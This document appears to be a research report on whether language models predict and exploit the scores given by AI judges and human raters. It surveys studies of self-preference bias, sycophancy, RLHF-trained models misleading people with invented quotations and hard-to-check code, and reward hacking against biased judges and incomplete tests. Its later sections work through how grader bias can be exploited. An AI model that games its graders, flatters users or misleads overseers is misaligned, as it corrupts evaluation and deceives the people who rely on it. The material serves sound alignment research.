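The error fell by an average of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.4, 0.6 for Claude and 0.4 for Gemini across the four sets of prompts. The model appears to have learned things that the three judges have in common, since the improvement should have been much smaller for Claude and Gemini if it had mainly learned GPT-5.4's quirks.

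At least part of the transfer may reflect a general correction for overconfidence rather than a fine sense of quality. The untrained model was often overconfident, so learning to predict lower scores would reduce its error with any judge stricter than it had expected. Claude was the strictest of the three judges, and the error fell most with Claude on three of the four sets of prompts.

Judges can also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that judges using the same prompt didn't make independent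 errors, even when they came from different model families. If most strong judges would accept the invented ridership figure, a model could learn to expect this from one of them and be right about the others.

A stricter test would use answers on which the judges disagree and check whether the model's predictions match GPT-5.4's scores or those of the other two judges. The test could also use a judge that makes different mistakes. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small judges were much less accurate, so a model might fail to predict their scores just because the scores were noisy.

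### Predicting a grade before answering

Ashley and colleagues wanted models small enough to run on a phone to recognize questions they should pass to a larger one. They tested eleven models, from the 0.9-billion-parameter MobileLLM to the 120-billion-parameter GPT OSS, on medical questions, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university exam questions. Given a question, each model predicted in one word whether a judge would rate its answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, received all the models' answers side by side, along with any reference answer the dataset provided.

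When the models had no help, their accuracy varied widely between datasets. Models trained to reason before answering often did better, while the smaller models typically did no better than random guessing and sometimes did worse.

The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they added a "report card" to the prompt, listing the model's most common grade on each dataset and in individual academic subjects. In the second, they trained four small models on questions labeled with the grades that their answers had received. The table shows the average change in accuracy for those four models over the five datasets.

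| Model | Datasets where its usual grade was "bad" | Change with report card | Change with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | 5 of 5 | −10 points | −2 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 of 5 | +55 points | +52 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 of 5 | +7 points | +24 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 5 | 0 points | +7 points |

Ashley and colleagues highlight gains of up to 55 and 52 points, both for Llama 3.2 1B. Across all eleven models, the report card raised accuracy by a mean of about 13 points and a median of 8.

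The results for Llama 3.2 1B suggest where its gains came from. With the report card, its accuracy rose by 91 points on competition mathematics and 90 points on scientific programming. It must therefore have been right at most 10% of the time without the card, either because it overrated itself or because it failed to give a valid grade. The card told it that its answers in both areas were usually bad, and it could become right at least 90% of the time just by repeating this. (The mathematics result is also fragile, since the test set had only eight questions.)

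A model with this kind of knowledge can be accurate without distinguishing between questions. If a judge called 80% of a model's programming answers bad, always predicting "bad" would be 80% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

The report card contains only information about usual grades, so most of the improvement it brings probably comes from predicting those grades. Training could in principle teach a model to tell easy questions from hard ones, but Ashley and colleagues observe that it worked best for the smaller models, whose grades were more concentrated. Always predicting the usual grade would also work best for those models. They compare their results with random guessing but give no figures for a model that always predicts its usual grade. MobileLLM's card listed "bad" for everything, but the model failed to repeat even that, and its accuracy fell.

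Another experiment suggests that models know something beyond the grade they usually get. Ashley and colleagues reversed the rubric so that the judge rewarded answers for being wrong, irrelevant or confused. The models' predictions became less accurate, but most models still beat random guessing on most datasets. The researchers infer that the models also drew on a sense of their own abilities or of how hard the questions were. They may be right, but the baseline is again random guessing, and a model's grades can cluster under a reversed rubric as they do under an ordinary one.

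Predicting before answering is also harder than predicting afterwards. The model doesn't yet know what it will write, and in this experiment it couldn't see the ten other answers the judge would see. Those answers affected the grading, as the differences between models shrank when the judge graded each answer alone.

### When the judge and the author are the same model

In Ashley and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B was both the judge and one of the eleven models, and without help it was poor at predicting the grades it would give itself. The report card raised its accuracy by 59 points on medical questions and 67 points on trivia, so its accuracy before was at most 41% and 33%. Having the same internal settings as the judge was evidently not enough to predict the grades well. As the judge, it also had reference answers and rival responses that it lacked when predicting.

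However, a model that judges its own work may be biased towards it. In an influential 2024 paper, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that model judges could recognize their own writing and tended to favor it. Later studies disagreed about how well models recognize their own writing. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to differences in how researchers ran the test. In their experiments, models did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone. Models also tended to claim the better-seeming text as their own, so a strong model could appear to recognize its writing when the other text came from a weak model. But most models still did better than chance when the other text came from a model of similar ability.

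St. Amand and colleagues also tested whether recognizing its own text leads a model to favor it. They trained three models to recognize their own text, then had them rank answers from several models. Two of the three ranked their own answers higher than before, while the third, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly ranked its own lower. The researchers then trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim another model's text as its own, and it ranked that model's answers an average of 1.14 places higher than before. This suggests that a judge's verdict can depend on who it identifies as the author.

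Labels alone can have this effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models make selections instead of writing text, which removed differences in style. When judges didn't know who had made a selection, they showed no preference for their own. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

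With ordinary text, hiding the author's name does little to stop model judges from favoring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied answers to medical questions and compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer, so that a high ranking for a good answer wouldn't be mistaken for favoritism. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the others did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. The paper describes the bias as an affinity for the model's own kind of output, which doesn't require the judge to recognize itself.

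Precise criteria don't remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. When a response failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss failures in its own code as in code from unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

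GPT-5's mistakes may come from repeated misreading rather than favoritism. A model that misreads a specification when writing a program will probably misread it again when checking the program, and then it will pass its own error. The same misreading would also lead it to predict a high score. If one model wrote the bus summary, predicted its score and judged it, it might accept the ridership figure all three times. Its prediction would match the judge's score exactly, but the match would be no evidence that the summary was good. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a different model as the judge.

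### Choosing drafts and asking for help

Zhang and colleagues suggest several uses for a model that can predict its scores. It could write several drafts and keep the one with the highest predicted score. When it predicts a low score, it could decline to answer or pass the question to a larger model. Each use would avoid running the judge on every answer. They haven't yet tested these uses, and Ashley and colleagues also leave for future work a full system for passing on questions.

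Choosing between drafts is the most demanding use of score predictions, because all the drafts answer the same question and the model's usual grade on such questions doesn't help. A model that predicts 8 for everything would have to choose at random. The untrained Qwen might often have to do the same, and even the trained model, with an average error of 1.3 points, could have trouble separating drafts whose true scores differ by a point or less. Researchers could test this by having a model write several answers to each prompt and checking whether its predicted scores rank them in the same order as the judge's scores.

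Much cruder knowledge can be enough for a small model to decide which questions to pass to a larger one. If the small model usually does badly at mathematics and well at trivia, it can pass on all the mathematics questions. But a developer could write that rule by hand. Prediction adds something only if the model can pick out the mathematics questions it would get right, or the trivia questions it would get wrong.

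The savings also depend on what it takes to make the predictions. A report card makes every prompt longer, and when Ashley and colleagues shortened the card, the predictions became notably worse. Training removes the need for the card, but a developer must then either keep a separate version of the model for predictions or accept that the trained model may give worse answers.

Other kinds of self-assessment may work better than a predicted grade for deciding when to decline a task. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to assess themselves in several ways on 38 tasks. The models' ratings of effort gave less overoptimistic estimates of success than their stated confidence did. These ratings were meant to predict whether the model would fail at the task, rather than what a judge would think of the result.

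That difference matters whenever the judge misses something. If the model in the bus example predicted its scores accurately, it would keep the draft with the invented ridership figure, because that draft would score higher, and it would have no reason to ask for help.

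## Predicting what human raters will approve

Reward models, and model judges that developers check against human ratings, provide plenty of evidence on how well models predict people's ratings of text in general. There is very little evidence on how well a model predicts people's ratings of its own output, probably because fresh human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. To study this, researchers would have to repeat Zhang and colleagues' experiment with people in place of GPT-5.4.

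The closest work simulates the human with another model. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to draft a response, predict the user's reply, and revise the draft until it predicted a satisfied reply or ran out of revisions. After each conversation, the simulated user also replied to the discarded drafts, so the small model could learn how each would have been received. On competition mathematics, the method reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and the predictions became more accurate with training. But the simulated user was a larger Qwen model with reference information about the task, and real people may be harder to predict.

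One reason is that users know things the model doesn't. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 responses that users had objected to in real conversations and asked models to improve each one, with and without the objection. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the objection and in 89% with it. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 26% and 53%. A model that could fully anticipate the objections would have gained little from reading them. These figures are rough because a model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24).

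### How closely models agree with people

Researchers usually treat people's agreement with one another as a ceiling for a model's agreement with people. On clear questions, models come close to it. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judge decided whether responses violated specific rules. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

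Agreement is lower on matters of taste. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), GPT-5-mini compared arguments about banning single-use plastics and agreed with the majority of human participants 72.0% of the time. Reward models have been even less accurate at predicting individual votes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports accuracies of 57% to 62% for several reward models of the time, and about 69% for combinations of judges.

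Models can also appear to exceed the ceiling. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the average ratings of 16 experts, while pairs of experts had a correlation of only 0.158. This comparison flatters the judge, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings. If pairs of experts correlate at 0.158, one expert should have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15:

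$$\frac{0.158}{\sqrt{\left(1+14\times0.158\right)/15}}\approx0.34$$

The judge still did about twice as well as a typical expert, but not four or five times. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found the same problem in evaluations of judges for software tasks, where pooling the labels of people who disagree often makes a judge seem to match or surpass those people.

The result also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap, and the experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. Making the judge 64 times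 larger didn't close the gap. A model that learned to predict the experts' ratings of its summaries might therefore be almost unable to predict the crowdworkers' ratings.

### When people disagree

GPT-4o's scores correlated less with the average human rating when raters disagreed more. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to prompts with no single right answer. Across all the responses, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the average human rating. The correlation fell to 0.37 for the 16% of responses that people disagreed about most, and to 0.16 for the most disputed 4%. It was slightly negative for the most disputed 2%, but that group contained only about 15 responses.

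Some of this decline would probably happen with any predictor. When ratings are spread across the whole scale, their averages tend to fall near the middle, which leaves fewer real differences to predict. Even so, a single predicted score poorly describes a response that half the raters love and half dislike. Predicting the share of raters who will give each score would be more informative.

Jiang and colleagues also asked people which of two responses they preferred. GPT-4o's scores correlated with these preferences at 0.24, and those of six reward models at 0.05 to 0.40. Scores based only on the probability a language model assigned to each text did better than GPT-4o's, at 0.31 to 0.46. Asking a model to judge quality is evidently not always the best way to predict what people will like.

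Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how well a model judge's scores predict individual users' votes. The votes came from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous responses to their own prompts. The judge, GLM 5.2, scored each response from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy alone. When the two scores differed, the higher-scored response won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. When the scores fell in different bands (low, middle or high), the higher-scored response won 64% of the time. Each prompt received only one vote, so the data can't show how often a second user would have agreed with the first.

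These users valued accuracy, but they also cared about length and formatting. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a typical user would choose a response scored 10 for accuracy over an equally well-presented one scored 7 only 57% of the time. The same user would choose a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one 60% of the time. An estimated 16% of users gave no weight to judged accuracy, and 42% preferred responses without tables even though the average user liked them. Some of these apparent differences between users may be changes in the same person's taste from one vote to the next.

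Knowing the individual user would therefore help a great deal. In simulations based on these estimates, Fradkin and colleagues chose the best of ten models' responses to each prompt. The response chosen for the average user beat the strongest single model's response 54% of the time, and the one chosen for the particular user beat it 65% of the time. Picking a model from the prompt alone did no better than always using the strongest one, partly because the same model's answers to the same prompt varied widely in appeal. The forecasts came from statistical models, so they don't show how well a language model could predict the appeal of an answer it was about to write.

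### Putting a reward model's preferences into words

If people's preferences are partly predictable, someone might be able to write them down. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, tried this at OpenAI. They searched for a written rubric that would lead a model judge to make the same choices as a reward model trained on human preferences. For any two responses to the same prompt, let $p$ be the reward model's probability that the first is better, and let $q_r$ be the judge's probability when it follows rubric $r$. The search looked for the rubric with the smallest average gap between the two, measured by the KL divergence:

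$$\min_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\ q_r)\,]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they move apart, so the judge must reproduce the reward model's uncertainty as well as its choices.

The search used reinforcement learning. A model wrote candidate rubrics, a judge applied each one to many pairs of responses, and rubrics earned more reward when they brought the judge's choices closer to the reward model's. The researchers then revised the rubric writer's instructions based on what had worked and repeated the process. For a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the rubrics agreed with its choices on about 76% of new pairs. When the researchers trained the rubrics on the users' raw votes instead, accuracy was only about 64%, probably because individual votes are noisier.

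The rubrics are easy to read and sometimes unflattering. The one for ordinary users favors concrete content such as code, lists and names, which it describes as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies." It also favors answers that accept the user's premise and confirm the user's view in a confident tone. A second rubric, for experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, penalizes invented details and false claims to have done something. The invented ridership figure in the bus summary is the kind of concrete detail that the first rubric encourages and the second forbids, although a grader without the report would still have to notice that it was invented. (The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so not all the differences between the rubrics reflect different tastes.)

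A rubric can therefore capture much of what a reward model has learned from people, but not all of it. Guessing would give 50%, and the judge's own idea of a good response probably accounts for some of the 76% agreement. Even when the rubric leads to the same choice as the reward model, its stated reason may not be the real one. A reward model might prefer lists, for example, because they tend to come with longer answers. Sodhi and colleagues say it is still unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion and training on the edited rubric would remove the corresponding behavior. Their method also finds the rubric by trial and error from outside the reward model, so its success doesn't mean that a model trained with that reward model could state the same criteria.

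### Approval without correctness

Training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). One model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. After the models were trained, people had three minutes to check an answer against the story, or ten minutes to test a program.

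Wen and colleagues used three training rewards. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed.

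| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first case, the raters did worse than chance. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

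The story results now look much weaker as evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories. Because the language model often couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify one, training could reward little except a plausible argument.

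Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with general votes, using a newer model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they hid the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the human study, the other story experiment or the programming experiment. The code for the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

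Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human grading. That is a fair reason to study graders who can't check the source, like the judge of the bus summary. Even with the stories, human raters who were short of time accepted many of the arguments that a reward model without the stories had favored. But developers would normally try to give both models the information they need, so the error rates in the table are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

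### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can be thought of as predicting the approval of one rater, whose opinions often appear in the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes the earlier evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Cheng and colleagues found that models endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the prompt gave. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

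More recent measurements also trace the tendency to human preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three models to grade 30,823 pairs of responses from two preference datasets. All three rated the responses people preferred as more agreeable, on average, than the ones they rejected. The graders differed more on how often agreement was inappropriate. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 30.6% of responses, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 32.2%, and the study's default grader 42.1%.

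These rates depend on models recognizing undue agreement the way people do, which they may not do well. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings of several traits in 300 samples of model behavior. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, the trait closest to sycophancy. The finding that people prefer more agreeable responses held for all three graders, so it is more reliable than any estimate of how often models are sycophantic.

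### Did the model represent its rater?

A model's approval can rise without any gain in correctness even if the model hasn't worked out what its raters would believe, as the programming experiment shows. Wen and colleagues suggest that models "may learn to predict and hack the human-written unit tests", but the raters took no part in training their model. It was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which favors programs that handle simple inputs, and people also tend to write simple tests. Whether a program passed the two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with a person's verdict, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. A program that passed the tests would therefore often get a person's approval too, even if nothing in the model represented a person.

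Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own model it did little better than chance. The method looked for signs that a program was wrong, so its failure doesn't show whether the model represented the people who would check the program.

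Sycophancy is somewhat better evidence, because the model's answer changes with the user's opinions. But a model could do the same out of a habit of agreeing with any opinion in the prompt. The two explanations imply different behavior when the user and the grader disagree. If a user calls a poem excellent and says a skeptical editor will grade the model's review, a model with this habit should still praise the poem, while a model that aims for the grader's approval should become more critical.

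## From predicting a score to raising it

A model that can predict its score can raise it by choosing the output it expects to score highest. This gives users better answers if the model has learned what makes an answer good, but if it has learned where the grader makes mistakes, the score can rise while the answers get worse. In this report, grader targeting means choosing an output for its expected score when users or developers would want a different one. It is hard to identify because training can produce much the same outputs in a model that doesn't predict its score.

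### The parts of a score

A score $s$ can be written as the sum of three parts:

$$s=q+b+\varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the quality the grader's designers wanted to measure. The grader's bias, $b$, is whatever it consistently adds or takes away for other reasons. The noise, $\varepsilon$, changes from one scoring to the next and averages to zero. In the bus example, the two points the judge gave for the invented ridership figure were bias.

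Researchers often measure a judge's bias by changing something about an answer that shouldn't affect its score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines a judge as biased if its average score changes when only the surface of an answer is altered and the facts and logic stay the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead compares model judges with people, and reports that their preferences differed most on length and vagueness.

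A model can raise its score without improving its answers only if it can predict the bias $b$, because predicting $q$ leads it to better answers and nobody can predict $\varepsilon$. The bias must also differ between the outputs the model is choosing from. The judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* favored their own answers by an average of 1.22 ranks, and GPT-5.6 Sol favored its own by 2.94. A model that knew its judge was a copy of itself could expect a bonus of this kind, but if all its drafts got the same bonus, knowing this wouldn't help it choose between them.

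### Choosing among four drafts

Suppose a model writes four drafts and the judge's scores contain no noise.

| Draft | Quality | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 6 | +2 | 8 |
| C | 5 | +1 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Draft B scores one point higher than draft A but is one point worse in quality, so a model that predicts the score keeps B, while a model that predicts quality keeps A.

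The usual cost is smaller than this. Let quality and bias vary independently from draft to draft, each following a normal distribution, with standard deviations of 1 point for quality and 0.5 for bias. The standard deviation of the score is then $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}\approx1.12$. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring draft beats an average draft by about $1.03\times1.12\approx1.15$ points. Quality accounts for 80% of the variance in scores and therefore for 80% of the gain:

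$$1.15\approx\underbrace{0.92}_{\text{quality}}+\underbrace{0.23}_{\text{bias}}$$

Picking a draft by quality alone would raise quality by 1.03 points and, on average, leave bias unchanged. A model that switches from predicting quality to predicting the score therefore gains about 0.12 points of score and loses 0.11 points of quality. Its users still get a better draft than a random pick would give them, and they would probably not notice the difference. The loss grows as bias varies more. If bias varied as much as quality, it would account for half of the gain in score, and quality would rise by only 0.73 points.

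With the same numbers, a model that predicted quality perfectly and knew nothing about the bias would still make predictions that correlated with the scores at 0.89, so accurate score predictions are weak evidence that a model could exploit its grader. To find out whether a model can predict the bias, researchers would have to take answers of equal quality and see whether the model predicts higher scores for the ones the judge overrates. Zhang and colleagues didn't separate predicting quality from predicting bias, and their results with other judges don't settle the question, because those judges may share GPT-5.4's biases.

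### How training can fit a bias without prediction

Reinforcement learning also selects high-scoring outputs, so the model doesn't have to choose them itself. If it occasionally writes drafts like B and they score an 8, training makes such drafts more common, regardless of what the model was computing when it wrote them.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the general argument that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, although researchers often describe reward as the thing a trained system is trying to get. If a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a can, training strengthens the robot's tendency to recognize trash and pick it up. The robot may learn that a button delivers the reward, but training has never strengthened any thoughts about getting reward, so the robot has no particular reason to press the button.

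Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training a system to reach the goal also trains it to reach red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it didn't produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as such.

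*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in reply, cites the writer gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. Reward-seeking can also develop on Turner's own account. If a system already acts on thoughts such as "this will be rewarded", and the actions succeed, training strengthens those thoughts. Turner considered this unlikely early in training, before a system had learned about reward, but had not analyzed systems that start out as language models. Turner has since given up this part of the argument because language models learn about rewards, tests and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins.

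According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a collection of narrow habits, perhaps one for each kind of grader, can earn as much reward as a general drive to get reward. The habits do worse on an unfamiliar task, where none of them fits but a model with the general drive could work out what the grader rewards. Training with only a few kinds of reward may therefore produce a model with a few habits, while more varied training favors reasoning about the reward itself.

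*Physics of RL toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* turns this idea into a simple mathematical model. On any one task, the expected reward is

$$p\,R+(1-p)\,L$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model reasons about reward, $R$ is its average reward when it does, and $L$ is its average reward when it doesn't. If $R$ is larger than $L$, training raises $p$. But training also improves the model's ordinary skill at the task, which raises $L$, and the advantage may disappear before reasoning about reward becomes common. With many tasks the result can change. If reasoning about reward carries over from one task to another and ordinary skills don't, each new task gives the reasoning a further push, and with enough tasks it wins. The rarer it is at the start, the more tasks this takes. The post warns against taking the details seriously, since the assumptions about what carries over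 are largely what produce the result, and nobody has yet measured them in real training.

Reports of reward hacking can often be explained either by selection alone or by a model having worked out what its grader would accept. For example, *SimHack* (2026) notes that a model that rarely hacks before training may find an exploit and quickly amplify it, so its initial rate of hacking doesn't determine when hacking will take over. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on a judge's rubric scores increasingly overstated how well its answers met the rubric, and the judge could still give them high scores.

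In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a model repeatedly revised an essay within a single session. The evaluator's scores rose while human scores fell. Training can't have selected the changes that raised the evaluator's scores, because the model's weights stayed fixed. Even so, the result doesn't establish that the model predicted those scores, because it may have followed the evaluator's feedback.

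### Telling the two explanations apart

A model with a habit that suits its grader and a model that predicts the grader's scores can produce identical outputs until the grader changes. If a developer replaces the grader, a habit fitted to the old one's bias may stop working, and the new scores will show this. A model that predicts scores could adapt as soon as it learned about the new grader. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the broader point that near-identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

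The most direct test is therefore to change what the model believes about its grader, without further training, and see whether its outputs change immediately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that models trained to hack rewards became more sensitive to beliefs about the grader, which suggests that training can strengthen both habits and attention to the grader.

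Researchers could make the test cleaner by inventing a quirk for the judge, such as giving extra points to answers that end with a question, and describing it to the model. No earlier training would have selected for this, so if the model began ending its answers with questions, it would have to be using the description. But it might take the description as an instruction about what the user wants, which the researchers could check by adding that the user dislikes such endings.

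Comparing a model's predictions with its outputs can also help separate selection from prediction. Suppose its answers contain more and more of what the judge overrates, but the model doesn't predict higher scores for those answers. Selection is then the better explanation, because no prediction the model can report is guiding its choices. If the model does predict the higher scores, the question stays open, because selection alone could still explain the answers. If outputs drift toward a bias before the model can predict it, selection must have started the drift, though prediction might take over later.

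Researchers can also suppress the model's internal activity associated with predicting the grader. If the part of the score that comes from grader bias then falls but quality does not, prediction was probably contributing to it.

### Training against judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when models train for a long time against a judge that imitates a stronger one. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, was the "gold standard" and scored answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which most of them had learned to do by copying gpt-oss-120b's.

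The researchers then trained three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, using the small judges' scores as the reward. They compared the training judge's scores with gpt-oss-120b's on 1,000 new prompts. The table shows how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) and what happened to the models trained with that judge.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Result according to gpt-oss-120b |
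|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning not copied | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning copied | 89.3 | High scores |

Almost all the trained models ended with nearly perfect scores from their own judge. When that judge didn't reason, gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same answers eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented it. When the judge had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising too.

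When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers, they found that the Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to mislead judges instead of doing what users asked. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn it about the strategy, but it still gave the answers high scores.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, learned a related strategy and scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. The two Qwen models trained with the single-answer reasoning judges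 did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

In terms of the split, gpt-oss-120b's score differed from $q$ because it had a bias of its own, and the judges that copied its reasoning probably copied some of that bias. Training against them then favored answers that fooled both those judges and gpt-oss-120b. A second judge can reveal only biases that the training judge doesn't share with it. The agreement figures didn't reveal the problem either. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but only one of them led to models that could fool gpt-oss-120b.

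The example with normal distributions can't produce such a collapse, because there the highest-scoring draft is better than average in expectation. Quality falls when an unusual kind of output has a very large bias. A draft with a quality of 1 and a bias of +8 would beat all four drafts in the earlier table. A handful of ordinary drafts would seldom include one like that, but a long training run has many more chances to produce one and then makes that kind of output common. The scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which fits this account. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest that the models discovered effective strategies after enough exploration.

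In this account, the models didn't need to predict a score. They never trained on scores from GPT-4.1, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the models could predict how any judge would rate their answers. The experiment is strong evidence that training can exploit a bias that several judges share, but it doesn't show whether score prediction played any part.

### Measuring the skill and the behavior together

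The closest study to date uses automatic tests as the grader. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to solve programming problems, rewarding them for passing an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. They measured real success with a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward. In their main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model eventually passed 86% of the incomplete tests. Its success on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

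At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it might pass such tests without solving the problem. Two model judges rated the replies. The model could first assess correctness at about step 27, discuss what the tests would accept at about step 47, and explain the loopholes at about step 103. It began hacking frequently at about step 164.

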